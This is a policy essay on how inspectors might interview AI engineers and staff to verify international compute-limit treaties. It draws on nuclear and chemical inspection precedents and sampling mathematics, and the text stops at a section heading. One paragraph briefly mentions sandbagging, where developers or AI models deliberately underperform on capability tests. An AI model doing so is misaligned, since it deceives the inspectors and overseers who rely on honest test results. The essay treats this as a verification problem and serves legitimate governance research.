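# Interview protocols for verifying agreements on AI development

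## What interviews add to the verification of AI agreements

States that agree to limit a technology usually want to check that the others are keeping to the limits. One way is for inspectors to interview the people who do the work and compare their answers with records, measurements and the state's own reports. Nuclear inspectors already question the operators of plants they visit. Researchers have proposed the same for agreements on artificial intelligence (AI), where inspectors would interview the engineers, managers and technicians who build large AI models. An interview protocol sets out who may ask questions, who must answer, what the questions may cover and what happens to the answers.

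Suppose a company in a state that has joined an agreement on AI development submits a declaration, a formal statement of its chips, computing work and test results. In it, the company states that a cluster of 1,000 AI chips spent 15 days in March training one new model from scratch, at a size the agreement permits. An inspector asks an engineer who worked on the training how the first day went. She says it went quickly because the team started from a model it had finished the year before, which does not fit a model trained from scratch. The inspector has found a discrepancy, an unexplained difference between an answer and a declaration. It proves nothing yet, since the engineer may have another project in mind or may use "from scratch" more loosely than the lawyers who wrote the declaration, but it gives the inspector a good idea of which files to ask for next.

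### What an agreement might limit

Whether the engineer's remark matters depends on how companies make a large model and which steps the agreement limits. A model consists of billions of numbers, called parameters, and a program that uses them to turn an input, such as a question, into an output. The UK government's *Frontier AI capabilities and risks discussion paper* lists four things that go into developing a model: computing power, data, algorithms and skilled people. The computing power comes from AI chips, processors that do many simple calculations at once. Companies install these chips by the thousand in data centers.

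Engineers collect the data and write the training program. The chips process the data in batches. For each batch, the program compares the model's predictions with the real data and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. This long first stage is called pre-training. In post-training, engineers train the same model further on smaller, carefully chosen datasets, or reward it for good answers, so that it follows instructions and handles particular tasks. Fine-tuning is one form of post-training. Engineers test the model during and after training, and each score or finding about what it can do is called a capability result. Any computation that sets or changes parameters counts as a training run, including post-training.

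Training runs are usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps that the chips perform. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) presents a draft treaty based on this count. Scher, Abecassis and their colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that wants governments to halt progress toward AI far more capable than people. The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and post-training runs above 10^23 FLOP. A developer planning a permitted run of more than 10^22 FLOP would have to report it in advance, open its code and data to review, and wait for written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site. Smaller runs would need no permission.

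How long a run of a given size takes depends on the number of chips, their top speed and their utilization, which is the share of that speed that real work achieves:

time = FLOP ÷ (number of chips × top speed × utilization)

Scher and colleagues count in units of Nvidia's H100 chip, with a top speed of 989 trillion operations per second, and would let nobody keep more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside monitored facilities. At an assumed utilization of 40 percent, the times come out like this:

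| Threshold in the MIRI draft | Effect | Time on 16 chips | Time on 1,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP | Larger runs need a report, approval and monitoring | 18 days | 7 hours |
| 10^23 FLOP | Ban on larger post-training runs | 6 months | 3 days |
| 10^24 FLOP | Ban on larger training runs of any kind | 5 years | 29 days |

The company's 15 days on 1,000 chips therefore come to about 5 × 10^23 FLOP, which is half the limit for a new model. But the draft treats any further training of an existing model as post-training, so if the engineer is right, the run used five times the post-training limit. An inspector could hardly tell from the electricity meter which kind of training took place, because the same chips doing similar work draw about the same power whether they start from a new model or an existing one.

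Scher and colleagues call their numbers best guesses. The numbers are strict enough that the ban would have covered both DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, which by the estimates they cite took about 4 × 10^24 and 5 × 10^24 FLOP to train. The draft also restricts research into better training methods, because a fixed threshold becomes less effective as methods improve. On the historical trend that the draft relies on, the computing needed for a given level of ability falls about threefold each year. Some of the restricted research needs only a few people and ordinary computers, so inspectors have very little to measure. Article IX of the draft provides for interviews to help verify this part of the agreement.

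### Four things to verify

Another agreement might require safety tests before release or restrict models for military use, whatever the models' size. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) argue that much of the checking is the same whichever rule applies, because inspectors must still find out which models, data and code a state's chips have been working on. They divide the checking into four claims about the inspected party, the state or company whose compliance is in question (they call it the "Prover", and the inspectors the "Verifier"). If all four claims hold, the inspected party cannot have broken the rules on a large scale.

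Inspectors need to check that the declared training runs happened as described. They can test this by partial re-execution, repeating sampled parts of a run to see whether they get the recorded result. In an interview, an engineer can supply details the files may leave out, such as what the model started from, why the run stopped on the ninth day, or who ordered a change of settings overnight. Long training runs are full of such incidents, so a team that invented a run would also have to invent incidents, and its members would all have to remember them the same way.

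Even if a developer describes a training run truthfully, the model may not have the properties the agreement requires. For instance, a company might honestly declare a training set that contains forbidden biological data. Test results can also mislead, because a developer with something to lose has a reason to make its model look weak. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) discusses the possibility that developers, or the models themselves, deliberately underperform in tests, which researchers call sandbagging. The staff who use a model every day know roughly what it can do. If they tell interviewers that in March the model did something it failed to do in the April tests, inspectors have grounds to run the tests again.

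Inspectors must also check that known data centers have no undeclared use. The main check is compute accounting, which compares the declared work with an estimate of what the chips computed. A modest amount of secret work could fall within the estimate's margin of error. Staff who allocate chip time can explain what ran during a supposedly quiet weekend, or whose jobs were repeatedly moved ahead in the queue. Their answers give inspectors specific dates and machines to examine, whereas the estimate gives only a total.

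Finally, the inspected party must have no hidden data centers. Interviews are badly needed here because inspectors cannot read logs or meters at a site they have not found, while people may still know something about it. Baker and colleagues imagine a state that builds a data center under water to escape satellites and then has to hire one of the few firms with experience of such work. Interviews could also pick up fainter traces, such as a team that lost half its members to a project nobody will name. But interviews are easy to avoid, because inspectors choose interviewees from organizations they know about. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) includes, among the ways to evade inspection, finishing the work in an organization that never registered as an AI developer.

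Baker and colleagues rate a verification regime by its weakest part, because a violator has to get around only one of the four checks and will choose the one with the lowest risk of detection. Interviews are therefore worth most where the other evidence is thinnest. Suppose, using invented figures, that records would expose a secret run with a probability of 0.6 and interviews with a probability of 0.3. If the two chances are independent, the probability that at least one method exposes it is 1 − (0.4 × 0.7) = 0.72. But if the inspected party forges its records and then drills its staff in the forged version, the chances are no longer independent. Both checks then fail together, and the combined probability falls toward 0.6.

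### Interviews, whistleblowing and intelligence

Inspectors could also learn what an engineer knows about a violation through whistleblowing, if she concludes that her employer is cheating and reports it, or through espionage, if a foreign intelligence service recruits her or reads her messages. Baker and colleagues distinguish interviews from whistleblowing, which is deliberate, because an interviewee may reveal a violation without intending to.

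A whistleblower program depends on someone being willing to take a risk, so its designers concentrate on anonymous channels, rewards and protection from reprisal. An interview program reaches everyone on its list, including people who would never betray their employer. Unlike espionage, it requires the inspected party's consent. But intelligence findings are hard for third parties to check, and states with weak intelligence services would have to rely on what states with stronger ones tell them.

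Some proposals combine interviews with whistleblowing. Wasil and colleagues point out that a determined state could cut its employees off from the inspectors, physically or digitally. They suggest regular meetings in person, for example semi-structured interviews, in which the interviewer has a set of topics and is free to follow up. If everyone on a team routinely meets the inspectors, a meeting does not by itself identify an employee as a whistleblower.

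Baker and colleagues rate interviews as relatively simple and backed by precedent, but consider their effectiveness unclear because it depends on whether accomplices can lie without detection. Large projects are harder to hide from inspectors. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 lists 287 contributors, and a conspiracy of that size would require a great many people to keep their stories consistent. A careful violator, however, would confine the secret to a small group and keep that group under surveillance. Automation also helps the violator, since fewer engineers need to know about a project when AI systems do more of the engineering, though Baker and colleagues expect that it would still involve managers, data center builders and people who oversee the systems. Reliable lie detection would make interviews more effective, but Baker and colleagues decline to recommend developing it because of its potential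 for abuse.

Scher and Thiergart are more confident, judging interviews likely to be effective and rating their feasibility "high", with less than a year of preparation. Both papers treat interviews as something states could begin soon, while many of the chip-based methods need years of development. The cautious verdict on effectiveness is better founded, because both teams worked from earlier literature and conversations with experts (18 formal interviews, in Baker's case), and neither tested whether inspectors could catch AI developers in a prepared lie. Earlier treaties don't settle the question either. They show that states can put a measure into practice, but, as Scher and colleagues remark about their own draft, this doesn't guarantee that the measure will achieve its purpose.

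The size of the violation also matters. Baker and colleagues limit their analysis to work that occupies thousands of chips for several months. At the same 40 percent utilization, 3,000 H100s running for three months would perform about 9 × 10^24 FLOP, nine times the ceiling in the MIRI draft. A run just over that ceiling could use far fewer chips and probably a smaller team, leaving fewer witnesses.

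### The proposals since 2023, and the position in December 2026

Early work on verification focused mainly on hardware and arms control. In 2023, Yonadav Shavit proposed chip logs that inspectors could analyze, and Mauricio Baker drew lessons for AI treaties from nuclear verification. Interviews with AI staff became a separate topic in 2024 with a paper led by Akash Wasil, which later proposals cite when discussing interviews.

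Those later proposals give little detail on what inspectors would ask. Wasil and colleagues, in a survey of ten verification methods, include interviews in inspections of AI developers, alongside document audits and code reviews. They spend half a sentence on the purpose of interviews, which is to bring out key staff's security concerns. Scher and Thiergart write three sentences on interviews. They say that inspectors should have access to personnel, and that the conversation should focus on compliance and take place on neutral ground with guarantees of privacy and safety. Baker and colleagues add that a narrow, agreed scope would protect secrets, and they refer to their plans for whistleblower programs for the kind of question they have in mind. The MIRI draft specifies which researchers could be interviewed and which governments would conduct the interviews, but leaves the method to a division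 of the future treaty organization.

As of December 2026, no such organization exists, and no treaty gives inspectors the right to question a state's AI developers. The United States and China, which would conduct the interviews under the MIRI draft, took some smaller steps in the autumn. In September they agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which was to meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026), and to set up a channel for handling AI incidents (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, 2026). In November Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen that humans must stay involved in major military decisions, but neither side has explained how that will work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

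## The right to question staff, and what nuclear and chemical inspections lend to it

An inspector can question an engineer about a training run only if a treaty grants that right and the engineer's government has joined the treaty. Older treaties give negotiators less to copy than researchers proposing AI agreements tend to assume. Scher and Thiergart credit interviews with "strong precedent", and Wasil and colleagues call inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) the closest precedent for inspecting AI developers. But nuclear inspectors have hardly any written right to question individual employees, and although chemical inspectors have a clear one, its limits would matter a good deal in an AI laboratory.

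### What nuclear inspectors may ask

The IAEA checks that states use nuclear material only for peaceful purposes. Its founding Statute grants inspectors "access at all times to all places and data and to any person" as needed to account for material or judge compliance. But in *IAEA Safeguards* (2008), Goldschmidt, who once ran the agency's safeguards department, writes that agency staff have not felt able to rely on this provision. Inspectors' powers in each country depend on the agreement it has signed.

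States that joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons sign a comprehensive safeguards agreement based on a model from the early 1970s. Under that model, reprinted in the NPT Briefing Book's *Safeguards Agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026), inspectors may examine records, take their own measurements, test instruments, and use cameras and seals. The list ends with "other objective methods" of proven feasibility and does not mention interviews. Inspectors have a right to explanations from the state. They can ask it to clarify a report, and they can verify what it says about the causes of a loss. If its explanations are inadequate, the agency can seek a special inspection after consulting the state. In practice, operators answer questions while inspectors examine the records, but nothing in the model agreement stops a plant from sending a spokesman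 instead of the technician who was on shift.

In 1997 the IAEA's Board adopted the Model Additional Protocol, after the agency had missed a secret weapons program in a country it was inspecting. By the end of 2025 such protocols were in force in 144 states. In *Transcript of Interview with Laura Rockwood* (2006), recorded by the US government's Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, the Protocol's main author says that the drafters avoided the word "inspection". They invented "complementary access", which allows technical staff to settle questions about a state's declarations before the questions become political. Inspectors normally give 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already inspecting the site.

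Article 6 of the Protocol lists what inspectors may do once they arrive. They can look around, take environmental samples, use radiation detectors, apply seals and, at some locations, examine production and shipping records. They can also use other objective measures if the agency's Board has agreed to them. Interviews are not on this list either.

Scher and colleagues write that inspectors on complementary access "may interview operators", and offer this as a model for their own draft treaty, but they are describing a practice rather than a written right. The difference matters once a state stops cooperating. The Financial Tribune reported that, during the nuclear negotiations with Iran, an Iranian official argued that neither the safeguards agreements nor the Additional Protocol provides for interviews with scientists. In LobeLog's *The Additional Protocol and Beyond*, the former French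 diplomat François Nicoullaud accepts that the Protocol doesn't list interviews, but thinks they could count as gathering information under both agreements.

Even when inspectors obtained interviews, their value depended on how far the state cooperated. The Security Council had given inspectors much wider powers in Iraq, but officials there at first put forward spokesmen who had been briefed beforehand. A former IAEA official estimates in PNNL's *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards* that questions about centrifuges that took about four years to settle could have taken four months. Goldschmidt says interviews in Iran had very little value when they took place months or years after the request, in a government office, with officials present and probably filming.

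Goldschmidt proposes that the Security Council impose a temporary protocol on states that have already broken their agreements. Under it, the IAEA could interview individuals within 24 hours, at their workplace or elsewhere, record the conversation and bring its own interpreters. Goldschmidt is a former head of safeguards, so his view that these powers needed to be written down is good evidence that the existing texts fall short.

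### The chemical weapons clause

Unlike the nuclear texts, the Chemical Weapons Convention gives inspectors "the right to interview any facility personnel", in paragraph 46 of its general inspection rules (US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, *Annex on Implementation and Verification*). Inspectors conduct the interviews to establish relevant facts, with representatives of the inspected state present, and may request only information that the inspection requires.

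The state's representative can object to a question he considers irrelevant. If the head of the inspection team insists and explains why the question matters, the team submits it to the state in writing. If the state refuses an interview or an answer, the inspectors may record this, with any explanation, in the part of their report that deals with cooperation. They complete the report within ten days, and the state can add comments. If cooperation has fallen short, the head of the inspecting organization asks the state for clarification, and informs the organization's Executive Council if uncertainties remain.

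Suppose these rules had applied when the engineer mentioned starting from an older model. An inspector asks which model, and the government representative objects that work from the previous year is irrelevant to a declaration about March. The inspector insists, so the question goes to the government in writing. A week later he receives a letter, drafted by lawyers, stating that the run was as declared. He has fully exercised his right to ask, but he didn't get the engineer's unprepared answer, which was the reason to hold an interview.

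Other paragraphs give the inspected state more influence over interviews. Its representatives may watch all verification activities, and it receives, on request, copies of the information inspectors gather about its facilities. It also provides or arranges the interpreters, which gives it considerable control over the conversation. The Convention gives inspectors broader rights when they investigate alleged chemical attacks. Acts Online's *Investigations in Cases of Alleged Use of Chemical Weapons* sets out that they may then interview victims, eyewitnesses and medical staff. An AI agreement could similarly give inspectors a modest right to interview staff during routine visits and a broader one once there is evidence of a violation.

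New START, the 2010 treaty on American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, shows how much inspectors can verify by counting. According to Wasil and colleagues, it provided for 18 on-site inspections a year, in which inspectors counted the warheads on deployed missiles and the nuclear weapons on bombers, and confirmed that each side had converted or eliminated the systems it said it had. Inspectors who can count warheads have little need to question the missile crew. For AI, the treaty is a good precedent for checking the number of chips in a data center, but a poor one for finding out what those chips were used for in the past.

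### Who should be in the room

Article IX of the MIRI draft says only that verification "could include" interviews with American and Chinese researchers, and it lets the researcher's home state oversee them "to ensure no misconduct". This is weaker than the chemical clause. The article does not require anyone to attend and has no rule for an overseer who interrupts.

Article IX would also let national officials ask the questions, so an American official could question a Chinese researcher, and vice versa. IAEA and chemical weapons inspectors work for international organizations, and a state can reject individual inspectors before they are assigned to it.

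An overseer is hard to reconcile with the private talks on neutral ground that Scher and Thiergart, at the same institute, had proposed a year earlier. He could travel there too, but the talks wouldn't be private if he listened, so negotiators would have to choose between oversight and privacy or find a way to combine them.

Governments may want an observer present to stop questions that are really about trade secrets, or attempts to recruit the researcher as a spy. The observer can also serve as a witness if the inspector later misreports an answer, and can clear up honest misunderstandings on the spot, such as a loose use of "from scratch". The United States would almost certainly insist on an observer, since American law already requires government personnel to accompany IAEA inspectors at all times during visits under the Protocol (*22 USC 8162*, OpenJurist).

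Interviewees are less candid when an observer is present. In PNNL's recording, a former inspector recalls officials surrounding interviewees to make sure that nobody departed from the party line. The observer also learns what interests the inspectors and can prepare the next interviewee.

Interviewing a researcher privately on neutral ground keeps her government's officials out of the room, but they can still question her when she returns, and may be more suspicious because she spoke alone. The same former inspector never believed that people would talk freely abroad, because their families stayed behind. Travel also takes up working days and separates the researcher from the files that would jog her memory. Sending a state's best researcher into a closed room with a rival's officials is also a real security risk, and I don't see either Washington or Beijing accepting it as a routine.

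The loss of candor matters less for some questions than for others. If an engineer describes how a run restarted on the ninth day, inspectors can check her answer against records even if an observer was listening. They have no such check when they ask about a project that colleagues refuse to name, so they depend on her feeling safe enough to answer. A sensible compromise would split each interview in two. The technical part would follow the chemical rule, with an observer present. Everyone would then have a short private part of the same length, so that nobody stood out. If negotiators copied the rest of the chemical rules, they would have to exempt the private part from the state's right to copies, or the observer could read what was said in it.

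### How far the nuclear comparison holds

An answer is more useful when inspectors can check it against something that the inspected party did not write. In nuclear safeguards, they can check it against measurements of the nuclear material. Suppose a plant starts the year with 100 kilograms of uranium, receives 40 and ships 35. Its books should show 105 kilograms. If inspectors measure 104.2, the model agreement calls the missing 0.8 kilograms "material unaccounted for", and the IAEA has to report it together with the limits of accuracy. If the operator says the uranium is stuck in the pipes, inspectors can measure how much is there.

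The nearest equivalent in AI is the chip-hour. The company's 1,000 chips had 744,000 chip-hours available in March, and the declared training run took 360,000. If the company also declares 250,000 for serving existing models to customers and 100,000 for repairs and idle time, 34,000 are unexplained, enough for about 5 × 10^22 FLOP at 40 percent utilization. A secret run of that size would be too small to fall under either of the MIRI draft's bans, but well above the size at which a developer must report it. An inspector can ask the staff who allocate chip time where those hours went.

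Up to this point the comparison works well. Scher and colleagues see the same bargain in both fields, in which a state keeps a useful technology in return for letting others monitor its use. They also note that the IAEA already monitors working plants with more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals. Wasil and colleagues argue that the agency has shown that thorough inspections are feasible at sensitive, high-tech sites, though AI inspectors would need different expertise because they would examine software and computing rather than material.

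Uranium can still be examined after the work ends, but computing leaves only records, which the inspected party usually keeps. Inspectors therefore need their own instruments in place before the computing starts. Laboratory tests can also show how highly uranium has been enriched, whereas an hour of permitted computing looks much like an hour of forbidden computing. Partial re-execution comes closest to such a test, but it requires access to the code and data.

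Copying is a worse problem because no stocktaking will reveal it. Diverting uranium leaves a plant with less of it, but copying a model leaves the original in place. Inspectors may have to rely on people to tell them who had access to the files and where a copy went. AI inspectors would therefore need interviews more than nuclear inspectors do, but would have less evidence to check the answers against.

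AI also changes faster than treaties. The Additional Protocol took five years to negotiate, by Goldschmidt's count. If the computing needed for a given ability fell threefold each year, as the MIRI draft's trend has it, it would fall 243-fold in that time. A model that takes 10^24 FLOP today would then take about 4 × 10^21, which is below the draft's reporting threshold. The Protocol partly addresses this problem with technical annexes, which the IAEA's Board can amend on expert advice. Amendments take effect after four months. An interview clause should likewise leave its technical lists to an annex.

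A treaty binds states, so when AI developers are privately owned, each state must compel its companies to make staff available. The chemical rules already cover commercial plants, but existing AI law does little to help with this step. Under Articles 91 and 92 of the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, the European Commission can demand documents and information from the developer of a general-purpose model and evaluate the model itself, using source code if necessary. Neither article expressly allows it to interview employees. The EU's Digital Services Act, by contrast, allows the Commission to interview anyone who consents.

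American nuclear legislation would also be an awkward template. Article IX is about research, but the American law, as CounselStack reproduces it, excludes personnel data and research data from inspections unless the Protocol requires them.

Secrets are also harder to protect in interviews. Under the Additional Protocol, a state can ask for "managed access" and cover a machine or a screen before inspectors walk past. It can't do the same with an engineer's knowledge, and she could reveal a valuable training method in one sentence. Rockwood is sure that the Protocol would not exist today without strong confidentiality rules, and AI companies would surely demand stricter ones.

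Some of the sharpest criticism of the nuclear model comes from people who ran it, including Goldschmidt and his successor, Olli Heinonen. Heinonen warned that inspectors could not convincingly certify compliance without unfettered access to people and sites, as quoted in Iran Watch's *Is the Additional Protocol Sufficient to Verify Iran’s Nuclear Program?*. The nuclear system was also built mainly for states without nuclear weapons. Rockwood notes that the Russian and Chinese protocols provide for no access at all, and that the American one excludes matters of national security. The MIRI draft, by contrast, would have the two leading AI powers question each other's researchers. The Chemical Weapons Convention binds the United States and China on the same terms, so it is the better starting point for the clause on questioning staff. Nuclear safeguards are more useful for designing the accounting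 that makes the answers checkable.

### What an interview clause must settle

Neither model sets the right scope for interviews. The term "facility personnel" suits a chemical plant, but it could miss an engineer who runs a training job from another city and never enters the data center. Article IX covers researchers but not the technicians and schedulers who know how the chips were used. A better clause would cover anyone who worked on, managed or supplied the declared computing during a fixed period, including contractors and people who have since left. It would limit questions to facts that help verify the declaration.

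The nuclear rule of 24 hours' notice is reasonable for announcing a visit but too long for naming interviewees, because a day is enough time to coach a witness. Inspectors could announce the site and date in advance and name the interviewees on arrival. The state would still need a deadline for producing them, perhaps 24 hours, as in Goldschmidt's draft.

The state, the employer or the individual can refuse an interview, and the clause should treat these refusals differently. If the state refuses, inspectors should record this in their report, as under the chemical rules, and be allowed to ask for other evidence. An individual may refuse for innocent reasons. The former inspector in PNNL's recording remembers a man who at first refused to meet him, then berated him throughout their eventual meeting. He concluded that the man was sincerely angry and had no part in any concealment. An AI researcher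 may also fear prosecution, since Article IX requires states to punish restricted research. The clause must specify whether prosecutors can use her answers against her.

If observers attend, the clause should set their number and let them object to questions but not answer them. Inspectors should bring their own interpreters. They also need a record they can take away. Goldschmidt describes recordings that the inspected state made and kept on its territory under the IAEA's seal, which made it harder for headquarters to analyze what people had said. Both sides could sign a transcript of the attended part of an interview before the inspectors leave, much as a state representative countersigns the preliminary findings within 24 hours under the chemical inspection rules.

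Protection from reprisal is the largest gap in the older texts. The chemical rules give inspectors the inviolability of diplomats but give no comparable protection to the employees who answer their questions. Article X of the MIRI draft goes further by forbidding retaliation against people who report violations in good faith, cancelling contract terms that would silence them, and offering them and their families asylum. But it might not cover an engineer who reveals something without knowing that it matters, or one who truthfully says that all is well and is fired for talking, because neither clearly reported a violation. The protection should cover anyone who answers inspectors' questions, whatever the answer. Article IX already proposes that inspectors monitor the employment of researchers in sensitive fields, and the same checks would show whether people who gave interviews still had their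 jobs months later.

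## Choosing whom to interview

An interview clause that covers everyone who worked on, managed or supplied the declared computing could apply to thousands of people, and inspectors can question only some of them. They have to work out who would know about a violation, whether the inspected party has named those people, and how many of them to interview.

### Who would know

Baker and colleagues match each kind of violation with the staff who would have information about it. The table simplifies their list, and its last column adds invented examples.

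| Violation | Staff who would know | What one of them might have noticed |
|---|---|---|
| False declaration about a training run or test | Researchers and engineers on the declared work | The model started from an older one |
| Undeclared work in a known data center | Researchers and engineers who did it, or who altered permitted work to hide it; staff who manage the cluster | Chips were busy on a weekend that the company declared as idle |
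| Hidden data center | Researchers and engineers who use it; people who design, build, maintain and guard it; suppliers of chips, power and equipment; finance, procurement and legal staff | An invoice for cooling equipment gave an unfamiliar address |

Officials or managers also have to order and coordinate all these violations, and specialists have to defeat any monitoring devices that inspectors have installed. These people know the most, but they have the most to lose and will have prepared their answers. Inspectors may learn more from someone who saw one odd detail and had no part in the plan.

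The most important people to interview about hidden data centers are those outside research. A researcher can train a model over a network connection without knowing which city the chips are in, and a violator can pick a small research team for its loyalty. The violator has less choice about who builds the data center. Nvidia rates an H100 chip at up to 700 watts, so 3,000 of them need about two megawatts before cooling. People have to install that power supply, deliver the equipment, guard the building and pay the bills. Many of them work for contractors, and some of the suppliers may be in other countries, where the violator can't easily watch or threaten them.

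The drawback of interviewing an electrician is that she may not know what the building is for. Her foreman may have told her it was a cold store. Her account becomes useful when inspectors compare it with someone else's, such as that of a shipping clerk who sent server racks to the same town.

Suppliers can also be too large for inspectors to interview every employee. Baker and colleagues note that TSMC, which manufactures most advanced AI chips, and Amazon's cloud business each have around 100,000 employees. Interviewing everyone at one of these companies for half an hour would take 50,000 hours, so inspectors would have to focus on the staff who handle large orders or work at large sites.

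By contrast, few people have the skills to defeat monitoring built into the chips. One academic told Baker's team that the United States has 100 to 200 hardware security researchers, counting graduate students, and that the few groups best at attacking hardware know each other. Another estimated that Europe has 200 or more serious researchers. Inspectors could plausibly meet most of the leading researchers and ask whether any of their colleagues have left for a project that those colleagues won't describe.

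### Testing the staff list

Inspectors would usually start from a staff list that the inspected party supplies, and a violator has a reason to leave out the people who know most. Baker and colleagues suggest checking the list against public sources, such as publications and social media. If an engineer published several papers on training methods while at the company, then stopped publishing and is missing from the list, inspectors should ask where she went, though she may just have changed jobs. This check is weaker for people who never publish, including most of those who schedule chips or repair servers.

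Inspectors can also test whether people have the knowledge their role requires. Someone listed as head of data for a training run should be able to explain, without notes, roughly where the data came from and what was wrong with the first version. An impostor could memorize a page of facts but would struggle with follow-up questions. Real managers forget details too, so a poor answer is a reason to talk to the manager's team before drawing conclusions.

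The size of a team can also suggest that a company's staff list is incomplete. Suppose other companies employ 12 to 20 people to run a cluster of 1,000 chips, and the company being inspected lists five. It may be unusually efficient or rely on contractors, or it may have left people out. Inspectors could compare the list with building passes and payroll, though the company keeps those records too.

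A false list is risky for the violator because, as Baker and colleagues point out, anyone it sends to an interview could expose the deception. Inspectors can increase that risk by asking each interviewee whom they worked with. If four engineers mention a colleague who isn't on the list, the company has to explain the omission.

Academic interviewers also find participants through recommendations and professional contacts, which produced ten of the 25 interviewees in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026). Field and colleagues invited 182 researchers in all, and only about one in seven agreed to talk. That response rate is acceptable in a study of opinions, but inspectors who relied on volunteers could miss the people with something to hide.

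### Group visits

An employee who wants to tell inspectors something has to reach them without her employer noticing. Baker and colleagues observe that the usual tools for secure communication, such as encrypted messages, don't protect someone whose computer is compromised or who works in view of a camera. They propose that the inspected party regularly send relevant employees to a building that the inspectors secure, perhaps an office near the company's own. Every visit would be the same length.

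Suppose 30 employees go on the same day and each spends 20 minutes alone with an inspector. One of them describes a secret training run. Her employer can see who went and for how long, but that doesn't distinguish her from the other 29. The private part of the interview could take place during these visits.

Interviewing 30 people protects an informant among them only if the inspectors are careful afterwards. If they soon ask for a file that only four of those people knew about, the employer has four suspects instead of 30. The inspectors could wait and include the file among a dozen others in their next routine request, although the delay gives the employer more time to destroy evidence. Asking a standard set of routine questions in each interview would also help. If the employer later asks the informant what was discussed, she could truthfully describe those questions and leave out the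 rest.

Interviewing everyone on a team of a few hundred doesn't take long. Twenty minutes with each of 287 people comes to about 96 hours, which three inspectors could finish in four working days. But interviews this short are better for giving people a chance to speak than for asking detailed questions about a training run. For detailed questions, inspectors would need longer interviews, again of equal length, with fewer people.

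### How many people to draw

Suppose ten of the 287 contributors listed for GPT-4 know about a violation, and inspectors draw 30 names at random for long interviews. The first name misses all ten with a probability of 277/287. If it does, 286 names remain, of which 276 know nothing, so the next misses with a probability of 276/286, and so on for 30 names:

P(at least one) = 1 − (277/287 × 276/286 × … × 248/258) = 1 − 0.33 = 0.67

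The inspectors have about a two in three chance of meeting at least one person who knows. For a list of N people, of whom K know, and n interviews, the formula is:

P(at least one) = 1 − C(N − K, n) ÷ C(N, n)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b people from a.

Published lists of contributors give some idea of N. Baker and colleagues counted 529 names for Meta's Llama 3, including 222 "core contributors", and 1,254 for Google DeepMind's Gemini, including 712 core contributors. OpenAI listed 287 contributors, 85 of them core. These models date from 2023 and 2024, and the companies didn't define contributors in the same way. The lists also probably leave out many potential witnesses, such as data center workers and suppliers' staff, and OpenAI's excludes the Microsoft employees who supported the training.

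A larger team gives inspectors more witnesses only if more people know the secret. If the same ten people were among Llama 3's contributors, 30 interviews would have a 45 percent chance of reaching at least one of them, compared with 22 percent if they were among Gemini's.

Meeting someone who knows doesn't mean learning anything from her. Let r be the probability that an informed person reveals something useful when interviewed. Each of the K people then has a probability of about r × n/N of being in the sample and revealing something, which gives:

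P(discovery) ≈ 1 − (1 − r × n/N)^K

If r is 0.3, the chance of discovery in the GPT-4 example is about 27 percent. The 0.3 is invented, and the result depends heavily on it. The chance is 10 percent if r is 0.1 and 42 percent if r is 0.5.

This formula assumes that each informed person's chances of selection and of a slip are largely independent of everyone else's. Compartments, which restrict each group to the information it needs, can make the chances of selection depend on each other. Suppose the 287 people work in about 29 teams of ten, and everyone who knows is in the same team. If the inspectors draw individual names, they still have a 67 percent chance of reaching someone who knows. If they draw three whole teams because this is easier to schedule, the chance falls to about 10 percent for the same number of interviews. Inspectors should therefore draw individual names.

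Compartments can also reduce the number of people who know about a violation. If it falls from ten to three, 30 random interviews have only a 28 percent chance of reaching at least one of them. It is uncertain how far companies can compartmentalize. Buck and Anders, in *How useful is the information you get*, an essay on the blog of the AI safety group Redwood Research, describe AI companies as partly compartmentalized. They guess that a technical employee still has more than half of the information that the chief executive has and a well-connected outside researcher lacks. That would be encouraging for inspectors, but the guess is about companies in normal times, and a company hiding a treaty violation would surely try harder to restrict what its employees know.

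A shared cover story makes people's answers depend on each other. Suppose the violator has given everyone the same account, which has a 30 percent chance of containing a mistake that any informed interviewee would expose. The table compares this with the case in which each person independently has a 30 percent chance of slipping.

| Random interviews, out of 287 people | Chance of reaching someone who knows | Chance of discovery if people slip independently | Chance of discovery with one shared story |
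|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 67% | 27% | 20% |
| 100 | 99% | 67% | 30% |
| 287 | 100% | 97% | 30% |

If people slip independently, inspectors can make up for a low chance of catching a slip in each interview by holding more interviews. If everyone has learned the same story, inspectors gain almost nothing after the first hundred interviews. They would do better to change the questions or ask about details that nobody thought to rehearse. Real cases probably lie between the two columns, since people who learn the same story still remember it differently.

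A recent study at Anthropic suggests what outsiders can manage in practice. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that a small team from METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks in 2026 studying how much AI was speeding up the company's research. The team interviewed roughly 15 employees and also used staffing data, computing data and staff surveys. It had the company's cooperation and wasn't looking for a concealed violation. In the GPT-4 example, inspectors who held 15 interviews would have a 42 percent chance of meeting someone who knew.

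Small samples are better for finding a violation than for showing that there is none. A single specific answer can lead inspectors to the right file, but "28 of 30 employees saw nothing unusual" is weak evidence of compliance. METR (2026) similarly found that a staff survey in an Anthropic risk report provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of the survey's sample size and the way it framed its questions.

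### Random and targeted selection

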